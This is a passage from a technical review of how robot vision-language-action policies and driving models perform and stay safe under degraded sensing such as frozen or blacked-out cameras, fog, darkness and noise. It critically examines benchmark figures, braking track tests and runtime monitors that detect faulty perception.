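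Ten trials per condition are enough to detect only large differences. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for nine successes in ten trials, and about 24% to 76% for five. These results support the view that the wrist camera is important, but they don't establish whether freezing the scene image is worse than blacking it out.

Frozen images tended to push joints towards their limits in simulation, but the real arm did not consistently reproduce this either. Its controller capped the size of each movement and kept every joint at least one degree inside the firmware's limits, which blocked some of the behaviour that had looked most dangerous in simulation. This suggests that simple controller limits are worthwhile whatever the model does. It also means the 85.3% rate of excessive joint speed better describes what π0.5 would attempt than what a well-protected robot would do.

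Evidence from other real arms is equally thin. Fan and colleagues labelled videos of an inexpensive arm, the SO-101, and found 4 unsafe episodes among 26 successes. The cameras were working, and the test covered only two of their eight types of limit. They also warn that their simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. Their simulated scenes contain no people, so every figure for unwanted contact concerns objects and furniture.

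### Two repairs that raise success

Robots can be trained for camera faults. Suh and colleagues retrained the π0.5 model with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training samples. In the Spatial suite, with proprioception, training on scene-camera blackouts raised success from 22.0% to 94.0% when the scene image was black and from 2.7% to 53.0% when it was frozen, although the model had never trained on frozen images. Training on wrist-camera blackouts raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% with a black wrist image and from 0% to 30.0% with a frozen one.

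The effects on safety were mixed. When the scene image froze, the arm moved other objects in 6.0% of episodes after training on scene blackouts, down from 25.3%. But for the version without proprioception, training on wrist blackouts raised the rate of unwanted contact from 5.9% to 10.0% when the wrist image froze, while success stayed at or near zero. When the wrist image was blacked out, the same training raised the rate of unwanted contact from 0.4% to 3.5% as success rose from 0% to 56.0%. Part of that increase probably came from the arm doing more, since the model also made unwanted contact 2.3% of the time with working cameras.

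The other repair needs no retraining. When an image is entirely black or exactly repeats the previous one, software replaces the model's internal features for that image with the average features of normal images. This removes misleading information about the past but doesn't provide any information about the present. The results below are for π0.5 with proprioception on the Spatial suite.

| Fault | Success without repair | Success with repair | Change in episodes where other objects moved |
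|---|---|---|---|
| Scene black from start | 22.7% | 64.7% | +6.7 points |
| Scene frozen from start | 6.0% | 68.0% | −15.3 points |
| Wrist black from start | 23.3% | 24.0% | +2.0 points |
| Wrist frozen from start | 0.0% | 26.0% | −16.0 points |
| Wrist black from grasping | 76.7% | 50.7% | +0.7 points |
| Wrist frozen from grasping | 68.7% | 47.3% | 0.0 points |

Replacing a frozen image early in the task improved both success and safety. Replacing a black scene image nearly tripled the success rate but doubled the rate at which the arm moved other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had suppressed movement, whereas the model may respond to the average features as if they were a valid view. When a wrist camera fault began around the time of grasping, the repair greatly reduced the success rate. A robot would therefore need to determine which camera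 had failed, how it had failed and whether the gripper was holding something before using this repair.

### Measuring risk before a violation

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and table edges into 66 simulated tasks. For each hazard, they calculated a signed safety margin, such as the distance to a hot pan minus the minimum safe distance, and counted a small positive margin as a warning.

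Three measurements are based on these margins. The first is whether any violation occurred. The second, cumulative cost, adds up how far the robot goes into the warning zone at each step, with larger penalties for going deeper. The third, exposure time, counts the steps the robot spends in the warning zone or beyond.

Suppose an arm must stay 5 cm from a pan, the warning zone extends another 3 cm, and the cost of each step is the arm's depth in centimetres past the zone's outer edge. An arm that spends 20 steps at 7 cm from the pan is 1 cm past that edge, so it has a cost of 20, an exposure of 20 steps and no violation. An arm that dips to 4 cm for one step has a cost of 4, an exposure of one step and a violation. Judged by cost alone, the arm that broke the rule would seem safer, so a test needs to report violations separately.

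Lyu and colleagues also sort episodes by both success and safety. OpenVLA-OFT's episodes were 42% safe successes, 6% unsafe successes, 37% safe failures and 15% unsafe failures. For ACT, a weaker policy trained to imitate demonstrations, the corresponding figures were 20%, 12%, 31% and 37%. ACT succeeded less often but was not safer, as more than half of its failures involved a violation. Under this scheme, many of π0.5's failures with a black wrist image would probably count as safe, and many of those with a frozen image as unsafe.

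More capable models were generally safer in these tests, but not in RoboCasa-365. One possible explanation is that weak policies cause accidents through clumsiness, which better training reduces, while stronger policies may still take unsafe shortcuts because their training doesn't penalise those shortcuts.

To test degraded perception, the team altered the images in steps. They changed the lighting, then the appearance of surfaces, then the viewpoint and what was hidden from view, and finally added an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the model. Measured unsafe behavior rose early, before the rate of safe success collapsed, so a robot could become considerably more dangerous while still appearing to work.

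The result is useful, but it depends partly on how the benchmark defines cost. Cost starts to build up in the warning zone, before a violation can turn a safe success into an unsafe one, so it will often rise first. The damage was greatest at the last two levels. Each level keeps the earlier changes, so the final one combines natural changes with a deliberate attack and is weak evidence about the effects of fog or a dirty lens. The test also used only 10 of the 66 tasks. Because the simulator calculates the margins from the true state, a real robot with a failing camera could not rely on the same cost as a warning.

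### Policies trained to respect constraints

Safety can also be part of training. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mobile robot to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping its expected total safety penalties below a limit. The robot incurred a penalty when, for example, it got stuck in a corner, hit an obstacle it had seen earlier or knocked over fragile items. A multiplier on these penalties adjusted the balance between safety and task success during training.

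In an object-finding task, the average penalty for safety violations was 1.85 per episode, compared with 12.36 for an earlier method without safety constraints, and the success rate was slightly higher. Across all tasks, the penalty fell by 83.58%. But the limit applies to the average, so single episodes can still contain violations.

Zhang and colleagues report that the safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar conditions. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), which proposes a competing method, tested SafeVLA's training method with new object colours and with dim or warm lighting. The table shows the average safety cost per episode. Its first column of figures is for a policy without safety training, tested under normal conditions.

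| Task | No safety training, normal | SafeVLA, normal | SafeVLA, new colours | SafeVLA, new lighting | SafeVLA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, small wheeled robot | 22.2 | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Navigation, household robot | 13.2 | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Fetching, household robot | 14.1 | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |

Cost rose in eight of the nine comparisons. The household robot kept most of the benefit of its safety training while navigating. For the small robot, and for fetching with new colours, the cost rose to about the level of a policy with no safety training. That policy might also have done worse under the same changes, so the safety training may still have helped somewhat.

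The success rate fell by at most five percentage points in any of these tests, even where the cost rose by more than half. Tayal and Nambi count an episode as a success only if it contains no violations, so most of the added cost must have come from episodes that would have failed anyway. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed nearly all of the increase in cost.

The paper's method had a lower cost in every condition, though its cost also rose in some of them, for example from 6.9 to 10.7 for the small robot with both changes. The method trains a second network, a "safety critic", to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and uses that estimate to switch the policy's training between completing the task and recovering safety. The paper attributes the method's robustness to the critic giving more cautious estimates for unfamiliar images and steering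 the robot to recover. That explanation does not fit the design, because the critic is used only during training.

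## What driving models do in fog, darkness and sensor noise

Most tests of driving models are open-loop, meaning the model predicts a path from recorded camera images but no car drives it. The results are distances between paths. It is harder to judge danger from these distances than from collisions, which researchers can count when they test a simulated robot arm.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who both work at NVIDIA, tested the company's driving VLA, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded clips of real driving. They had the model predict a path for each clip, first from clean images and then from images altered in eight ways. They added four levels of random noise, darkened the images to 0.4 times their normal brightness, brightened them to 1.6 times, and added synthetic fog at two densities, which they equate to about 500 m and 100 m of visibility.

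The main measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the 64 predicted waypoints and the car's actual positions. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gives an error of 6.32 m. In the table, "path shifted" means the path predicted from altered images deviated by more than 5 m from the path predicted from clean ones.

| Images | Average error | Explanation changed | Path shifted |
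|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightened | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Darkened | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The average error rose by only 0.09 m in heavy fog and by 0.30 m, or 15%, in the strongest noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the errors at the four noise levels, with a slope of about 0.05 m for every 10 units of σ. But each step of 20 units raised the error more than the last (by 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.14 m), so the line probably underestimates the effect of stronger noise.

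The last column looks far more alarming because almost half of the paths shifted in heavy fog, but how serious this is depends on what the 5 m refers to.

### What a 5 m deviation means

Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the deviation as the L2 norm of the difference between two whole trajectories. To calculate it, one squares the distance between each pair of waypoints, adds up the 64 squares and takes the square root:

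D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²) = 8 × (root-mean-square distance per waypoint)

A deviation of 5 m is therefore only about 0.63 m per waypoint. The published averages confirm that D can't be an average distance per waypoint. The mean deviation across all 15,968 comparisons was about 10.2 m, but the clean and altered paths each lay about 2 m from the car's real path on average, so they can't have averaged much more than 4 m apart.

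If the gap between two paths grows steadily from zero, D = 5 m means that they end up 1.07 m apart after 6.4 seconds. Sideways, that gap could put a car's wheels over the lane marking, but it couldn't put the car two lanes over. If the gap runs along the road instead, the speeds on the two paths differ by 0.17 m/s, or 0.6 km/h. The two researchers write that a deviation above 5 m is enough for a car to cross several lanes at highway speed, which would be true of a 5 m sideways gap but doesn't follow from this definition of D.

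The threshold is also small compared with the model's ordinary error. An average error of 2.00 m corresponds to a D of at least 16 m, so even the paths predicted from clean images differed from the human driver's path by more than three times the threshold on average. The 70.6% figure is therefore evidence that noise makes the predictions unstable, but not that 70.6% of them became dangerous.

### Changed explanations and changed paths

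When Alpamayo R1's written explanation stayed the same after the images were altered, its planned path deviated by a mean of 4.1 m in total, or about 0.5 m per waypoint. When the explanation changed, which happened in 34% of comparisons, the mean was 21.8 m, or about 2.7 m per waypoint. If the gap grew steadily, a total of 21.8 m would leave the two paths 4.7 m apart at the end, which is more than the width of a lane. A changed explanation therefore typically goes with a substantial change of plan, although the figures don't separate sideways gaps from differences in speed.

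Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted any difference in wording as a change, since a softer measure could understate a change in meaning. A switch like the one in their fog example, from following a vehicle to keeping the lane on a clear road, still scored above 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity.

Their two papers differ on how many of the changes matter. The first describes pure paraphrases as a negligible fraction of the changes. The follow-up, *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), finds that 71% of changed explanations kept the same category of action, and calls these surface rewrites. It also finds almost no correlation between how much of the text changed and how far the path moved.

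The link could partly reflect chance, because the model picks its words with some randomness. The researchers reset the random seed before each run to keep this from affecting the comparison. But a slight change in the image can shift the probabilities enough for the same random draw to select a different word, and the rest of the sentence may then change too. At the lowest noise level, which the researchers describe as typical of a camera, 18% of explanations changed while the average error hardly moved. Running the clean images twice with different seeds would show how much of this change is ordinary variation.

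### The explanation as an alarm

If explanations and paths tend to change together, a changed explanation could serve as a warning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated every path deviation above 5 m as an unsafe event and checked how often the explanation also changed. Across all eight conditions, it changed in 64.7% of the unsafe events (recall) and 10.2% of the other cases (false-positive rate).

| Condition | Recall | False-positive rate |
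|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Darkened | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 63.3% | 27.1% |

In heavy fog, about 944 of the 1,996 clips contained an event. The alarm caught about 566 of these, missed 378 and went off falsely in 107 other clips. About 84% of the alarms were therefore correct, mainly because events were so common. If only 1% of predictions were unsafe, about 6% of the alarms would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate. A car that ran the check once a second would produce about six false alarms a minute.

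The alarm also requires a clean image of the same moment, which a car in real fog doesn't have. It compares the explanation with one that the model wrote for that clean image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing explanations from successive frames, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the explanation alone, but have not yet validated either idea. Speed is another obstacle, because each prediction took 8 to 15 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor, and a car at 30 m/s covers 240 to 450 m in that time.

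The wording of a single explanation also gave no sign that the images were corrupted. The model wrote phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" with essentially the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted. The researchers suspect that when the image carries less information, the language part of the model falls back on phrases common in its training. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) offers some indirect support for this. It tested vision-language models on questions about driving scenes, and many of them did about as well with no image at all, possibly because "going ahead" is so often the right answer.

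### Stop signals and vehicles ahead

The average error rose most in scenes with a stop signal (by up to 0.36 m) and in scenes where the car was following another vehicle (by up to 0.34 m). Both depend on detecting one particular object in the image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report an error of 1.75 m for vehicle-following on clean images, but their follow-up lists lower clean-image errors for passing (1.54 m) and lane keeping (1.31 m). This undermines their argument that the model is most fragile where it normally does best, which relies on vehicle-following having the lowest clean-image error.

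The follow-up calculates how much noise can be added to each type of scene before its average error rises by 15%. Stop-signal scenes stayed within that limit even at σ = 70, while vehicle-following scenes did so only up to σ = 50. The limit is relative to each scene type's starting error, which explains the apparent conflict with the first result. Stop-signal scenes start from an error of 2.47 m, so a 15% rise is 0.37 m, just above the 0.36 m observed. For vehicle-following scenes, a 15% rise is only 0.26 m. The stop-signal result is also fragile, as only 56% of random resamples of the clips reproduced it.

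A model can also tolerate more noise in one type of scene than in another, yet make larger errors there when it fails. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the path deviations that came with changed explanations into six severity bands. In stop-signal scenes, 11.8% of these deviations fell into the top two bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. The lower of these two bands has a mean deviation of 76 m, which leaves the paths about 16 m apart at the end if the gap grows steadily. The difference between the scenes makes sense because a model that misreads a signal switches between stopping and going, while one that misjudges a lane edge usually drifts a little.

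The "high-severity" label on the top bands reflects how far a path deviates from the clean prediction, which is only a stand-in for real harm. Stopping for a green light can produce as large a deviation as running a red one. The six bands may not correspond to six kinds of failure, because they come from fitting bell curves to the data, and a smooth distribution with a long tail would also need several curves.

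### Filtering the images and removing the explanation

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested six standard ways to clean up images before the model receives them: two strengths of Gaussian blur, two of median filtering, an edge-preserving filter and JPEG compression. None gave a statistically significant improvement. The best reduced the average deviation by 0.7 m, from a starting level of 21 to 24 m. That starting level is about twice the average for the full set, so they probably used a harder subset of clips.

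The treatments reduced deviations of more than 30 m by an average of 9.8 m but increased those of less than 10 m by 7.9 m. The researchers conclude that a car should filter its images only when they are badly degraded. However, the same pattern would appear if filtering only changed the model's output at random, because clips chosen for unusually large or small deviations tend to be closer to the average on the next run. The test therefore gives little reason to expect selective filtering to help.

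In another experiment, the model could generate only one token (a word or part of a word) before predicting the path, so it couldn't write an explanation. The average error was 2.33 m without explanations and 2.06 m with them, and the error was lower with explanations in all nine conditions. The difference was largest in lane changes, at 0.91 m.

This is decent evidence that Alpamayo R1 predicts better paths when it writes an explanation first, but weak evidence that explaining protects the model against bad images. The error rose by 0.22 m from clean images to the strongest noise, both with and without explanations. In heavy fog, it rose by 0.08 m with explanations and 0.03 m without. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that error grew 15% more slowly with explanations, but that figure compares only the four noise levels and leaves out the clean images.

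The experiment also can't show that the content of the explanation guides the path. Cutting the model off after one token removes computation as well as reasoning, and puts the model in a situation that may have been rare in training. The researchers suggest a fairer control in which the model writes the same amount of meaningless text.

### Path error and collisions in RoboDriveVLM

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, compared several driving models on 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They simulated fog, darkness, snow, rain, excess brightness and motion blur, each at three levels, and measured how often a predicted path led to a collision and how far it was from the path the car actually took. All the models except UniAD and VAD use a language model. The team rebuilt two of these, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, from their published descriptions.

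| Model | Path error: clean | Fog | Dark | Collisions: clean | Fog | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.81 m | 0.84 m | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.35% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.75 m | 0.77 m | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.81 m | 0.85 m | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.50% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.08 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.55% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.62 m | 0.65 m | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.31% |
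| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 m | 0.41 m | 0.57 m | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.25% |

The errors are much smaller than Alpamayo R1's mainly because these paths cover 3 seconds instead of 6.4. In fog, UniAD's path error rose by 23% and its collision rate more than quadrupled, while OpenEMMA's path error rose by 14% and its collision rate didn't rise. So a small increase in path error, like Alpamayo R1's 0.09 m in heavy fog, could come with a large increase in collisions or with none.

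Path error and collisions can recover by different amounts. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers adjusted six driving models while they ran in severe synthetic fog. This removed 57.6% of the path error added by the fog but only 23.3% of the added collisions.

Liao and colleagues conclude that models with a language component are more robust, because their collision rates grew by a smaller factor. That measure favours models that already have high collision rates on clean images. OpenEMMA looks perfectly robust by this measure, yet it had more collisions on clean images than UniAD had in fog. The counts are also small, since 0.13% of 5,689 frames is about seven frames.

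Lidar and radar helped RoboDriveVLM a great deal in fog. The model performed worst in darkness, even though the team left the lidar data unchanged in that condition because lidar works in the dark. It evidently still relied heavily on its cameras, much as the robot arms relied on one camera when another was working.

The RoboDriveVLM paper attributes the weaker results of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA to their step-by-step reasoning, in which an early misreading can spread to later steps. This seems to conflict with the Alpamayo R1 experiment, but DriveVLM and OpenEMMA also take different inputs than RoboDriveVLM does, so their weaker results may not come from the reasoning. The two models also reason over several rounds of dialogue, whereas Alpamayo R1 writes one short explanation.

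### Why open-loop error cannot give a collision rate

Path error measures how far a model's path is from the one a human driver took, and does not account for anything else on the road. If the driver stopped 2 m behind a truck, paths that stop 3 m earlier and 3 m later have the same error, but only the later one hits the truck. Path error can also penalise good driving. If researchers add fog to a clip from a clear day, a model that sensibly slows down will move away from the recorded path, because the driver did not have to slow down for fog.

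Researchers usually count collisions on nuScenes by checking each predicted path against the recorded positions of other road users. This solves part of this problem, but the recorded traffic can't react to the predicted path. A cyclist who would have swerved keeps going straight, and the count leaves out how a driver behind, surprised by sudden braking, would have reacted.

The larger problem with open-loop tests is that the model's decisions don't affect where the car goes. Suppose fog causes a model to drift left by 0.2 m every second. In an open-loop test, each clip starts from the human driver's position, so the predicted drift reaches only about 1.3 m. On a road, each new prediction would start from wherever the car had drifted to, and after 10 seconds the car would be 2 m off course unless the model corrected itself. The model would also receive views from positions where the human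 driver had never been. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this compounding of errors in models trained to copy human driving.

Feedback can also help a model recover from errors. A vehicle hidden by fog at 80 m becomes clearer as the car approaches, so a model that misses it at first may still detect it in time to brake. Open-loop error can therefore overstate crash risk as well as understate it, and no fixed factor converts it into crashes per kilometre.

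*LaWanle* also points out that a model can lower its path error on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's own motion, and that open-loop and closed-loop tests rank driving models differently. The first point may help explain why Alpamayo R1's average error rose so little. Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered only the camera images, so the model always had an accurate record of the car's recent movement, which is much of what it needed to predict the next few seconds on a straight road.

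In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers a simulated car and determines the next image. Other kinds of driving model have been tested this way with degraded sensors. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), for example, uses the CARLA simulator and corrupts the camera, the lidar or both for an entire route. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. A car that finishes the route with a factor of 0.6 gets the same score as one that drives 60% of it without an infraction and then stops. Stopping may be the right decision in dense fog, so a cautious model and a reckless one can get the same driving score. *LaWanle* adds that CARLA's game-like images and small number of scripted scenes let models adapt to the simulator itself.

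Computing time is one likely reason for testing large models open-loop. Priyadershi and Frtunikj needed about 40 hours of computing for their main test. At Alpamayo R1's speed, a one-minute closed-loop drive with ten predictions a second would take 80 to 150 minutes, so 1,996 such drives would take thousands of hours.

### Track tests of automatic braking

Track tests measure whether a real car's sensors, software and brakes together stop it before it hits a target. Most of these tests concern automatic emergency braking, which only has to brake for an obstacle ahead, so they provide little evidence about VLAs.

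Darkness alone still causes many failures. The US motoring club AAA drove cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cars avoided the dummy at night 60% of the time, up from 0% in 2019. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) followed the 2019 procedure so that the night results would be comparable, but it tested only four sedans, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. In some of the other 40% of runs, the car may have detected the dummy and braked but still hit it at a lower speed.

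Clothing that makes people more visible to drivers can make them harder for a car to detect. AAA found problems when the dummy wore the high-visibility outfit of a roadside assistance worker. In October 2026, the German automobile club ADAC tested six current cars at night. n-tv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reports that their braking systems reacted late or not at all to reflective clothing. However, *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six stopped for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest. A test with one dark-clothed dummy therefore can't represent every pedestrian at night.

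Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured a production camera and a production radar separately by mounting them on a car and driving it towards standard targets. At night the camera's detection rate dropped sharply and its distance estimates got worse, while the radar was barely affected. The study did not test the effects of weather. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, also covers rain and fog in its 2026 rules, but it largely relies on data from public roads for those conditions.

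ADAC tested fog in a separate experiment, using a weather hall that can also produce heavy rain and a low artificial sun. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, from 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies, describes the set-up. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian, and ADAC repeated every run several times. With the half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² from the earlier stopping example, a car needs about 10 m to stop from 30 km/h and 23 m from 50 km/h.

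Avto-magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026) reports that none of the six cars tested got through every scenario without a fault. The Mercedes-Benz CLA did best and braked without a collision even in dense fog, so avoiding a collision was physically possible. The Nio EL6 has both radar and a camera, yet it reacted inadequately or not at all when visibility fell below 20 m. Radar works well in fog, so the cause may be the software, which might, for example, require the camera to confirm an obstacle before braking. A Tesla with only cameras handled rain and light fog well. In harder conditions it detected obstacles or warned the driver but did not trigger emergency braking.

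The BYD practically stopped reacting in heavy rain and dense fog, and it did not warn the driver that its braking system was limited or unavailable.

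## How a system can detect that it is perceiving badly

A car or robot needs a runtime monitor to give the kind of warning that the BYD did not. The monitor watches the system as it operates and raises an alarm when its inputs, internal state or outputs look unreliable. The simplest monitors examine the sensor data. Others check whether separate measurements agree, or examine the internal state of the neural network that interprets the data.

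### Sensor health

| Check | What it computes | Alarm | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Current time minus capture time | The image is too old | A faulty driver that puts a new timestamp on an old image |
| Repeated frames | Difference between successive images | The images are identical | An old image with small changes, for example from recompression |
| Exposure | Share of pixels that are almost black or white | The share is too large | Fog, which leaves most pixels grey |
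| Blockage | Change in each part of the image while the machine moves | One part stays the same | A machine that is standing still |
| Visibility | Loss of contrast with distance | Visibility is below a limit | A road with nothing to measure contrast on |

Checking for identical successive frames works because electronic noise makes every image from a real camera slightly different, even when nothing moves. In a simulator without noise, a paused robot can produce identical images, so the same check may raise false alarms.

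The fog formula gives one way to estimate visibility. Suppose two identical lane markings are 20 m and 40 m ahead, and the far one has 46% of the near one's contrast. The extra 20 m of fog multiplies contrast by e^(−20β), so β is about 0.039 per metre and visibility is about 100 m under the 2% rule. Worn paint on the far marking would produce the same estimate in clear air.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Every two seconds, the VLM labels the front camera's image by road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting. The team chose labels because VLMs are less reliable at predicting precise numbers. But the only weather labels are "clear", "heavy rain" and "dense fog", so the labels cannot show light fog gradually thickening. A car at 30 m/s also travels 60 m between labels.

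All these checks can run without the model that drives the car or moves the arm, so they can't detect when that model misreads a good image.

### Agreement between measurements

Suppose a camera puts a car 48 m ahead, with a typical error of 3 m, and a radar puts it at 40 m, with a typical error of 0.5 m. If both work normally, the typical difference between them is √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3 m. A difference of 8 m or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a monitor could reasonably raise an alarm. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, although a third sensor might. It also can't detect the failure when both sensors miss the same pedestrian.

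A robot arm that has only cameras to see with can check their images against its own movement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called *ActFovea* that does this for vision-language-action models (VLAs). From the joint angles and recent actions, it calculates where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should move. It then locates the gripper in the actual image and compares the result with its prediction. It also checks timestamps, searches recent frames for signs of a delay and looks for repeated content.

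*ActFovea* combines these comparisons into a consistency score between 0 and 1, moving uncertain scores towards 0.5. The risk score is one minus the consistency score, smoothed over time, with penalties for delay, a missing camera or poor calibration. The evidence then suggests a cause. For example, if the joint sensors measure 5 cm of movement and the image shows none, the image is probably frozen.

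Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in 2,000 simulated LIBERO episodes per condition. The table compares the monitor's success rates with those of a simpler one that stops the arm whenever images are old or repeated.

| Disturbance | π0 alone | Timestamp and repeat check | *ActFovea* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
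| Pattern covering part of each image | 49.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |
| Gradual errors added to the actions | 83.1% | 84.9% | 90.1% |

The simpler monitor correctly detected that the images were late, but it then waited for a fresh image that never came, so the arm never finished a task that π0 alone completed 76% of the time. A monitor therefore needs to identify the type of fault as well as detect it.

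When the images froze, *ActFovea* stopped the arm in all 2,000 episodes, after an average of two more actions. With the stopping procedure disabled, the arm made about 259 actions after the freeze. The simpler monitor's 100% rate of "unprotected failures" in this test overstates how dangerous it was. It held the arm still for 96.55% of its decisions and failed the test because it never entered a final stopped state.

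The tests did not include fog, glare or motion blur. *ActFovea* detects the pattern by looking for a limited region that appears suddenly after a period of clean images, but fog can cover the whole image and thicken slowly. It also checks mainly the gripper's movement, so it could miss glare that hides a person's hand nearby while the camera still shows the gripper correctly.

Problems other than a faulty camera, such as a slipping wheel, can also cause a mismatch between commanded and observed motion. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs) by pushing and turning simulated robots that were following a person, while the robots' cameras worked normally. In the most severe test, a sudden turn removed the person from view, and the models lost 81% to 95% of their normal success.

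The models' visual features contained information about the unexpected movement, but the models hardly used it. When Zlotnikov and colleagues mirrored the internal signal for the turn's direction, the robot's response changed only a few percent as much as when they mirrored the turn in the images. A monitor might therefore be able to use these features to detect a warning that the policy itself ignores. Small movements would be harder to detect because two of the models compress each earlier image to a grid of four cells, which removed at least half of the readable signal.

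### Disagreement and unfamiliarity inside the network

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, with the same design but different random starting weights. Suppose they estimate a person's distance as 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3 m from a clear image, and as 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 m from a foggy one. The average is 1.2 m both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.06 m to 0.42 m. The monitor uses this spread to measure epistemic uncertainty.

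Ensembles take a lot of computation, since developers must train and run every member. The members can also all make the same mistake. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that ensemble members often converge to similar functions. If fog completely hides a car, the image may closely resemble an empty road, and five networks trained on the same clear images may all detect no car. The spread of their predictions would then be close to zero.

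Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection (SCOD) needs only one trained network. As Yun and Azizan explain, it first measures how strongly the training data constrain different combinations of the network's weights, and stores a compressed "sketch" of the result. It then gives a new image a high score if the network's output depends on combinations that the training data left loosely constrained. They cite results in which SCOD often matched or beat ensembles at detecting unfamiliar input. Their own controller can use the score from either method to set the size of its safety margin. The score could still be low if a car is hidden and the image looks like a familiar road.

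A third approach measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training data. Keller and colleagues use the formula

u = 1 − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

Here k lists the new input's similarity to each stored training example, K contains the similarities among those examples, and λ is a small constant. Two inputs a distance d apart have similarity e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a single stored example and λ = 0.001, the uncertainty u is 0.001 at zero distance, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ.

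The team tested this score on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model for robots. The score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as disagreement between two policies did, and took as little as a fiftieth of the time to compute. Because the ensemble had only two policies, the test does not show how the score compares with disagreement among five. The team also found that the ranking test mainly measures how well a score identifies tasks that the training data cover well. It is a weaker test of how well the score predicts which attempts at a given task will fail.

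Separate scores for the camera image, the instruction and the robot's state can show which input is unfamiliar. A score computed from all three together can also detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar inputs. That could help detect a frozen image, which doesn't match the robot's current joint angles.

Unfamiliar input doesn't always cause failure. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, changed the colours in simulated scenes from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. Repainting the walls barely changed SmolVLA's failure rate, from 26% to 27%, but making the objects red raised it to 47%. A monitor that raised an alarm for every new appearance would often stop a robot that was working well.

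### Failure detectors for VLAs

A failure detector estimates directly whether the robot is going to fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains one on successful and failed episodes. At each step, a small network converts the last-layer features of the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model into a score between 0 and 1. One version adds up the scores over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step.

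Researchers often evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. *SAFE* averaged 0.78 on tasks it was not trained on. Scores based on the probabilities the VLA assigned to its action tokens averaged only 0.54 to 0.62, so the VLA's confidence in its actions was a poor indicator of failure.

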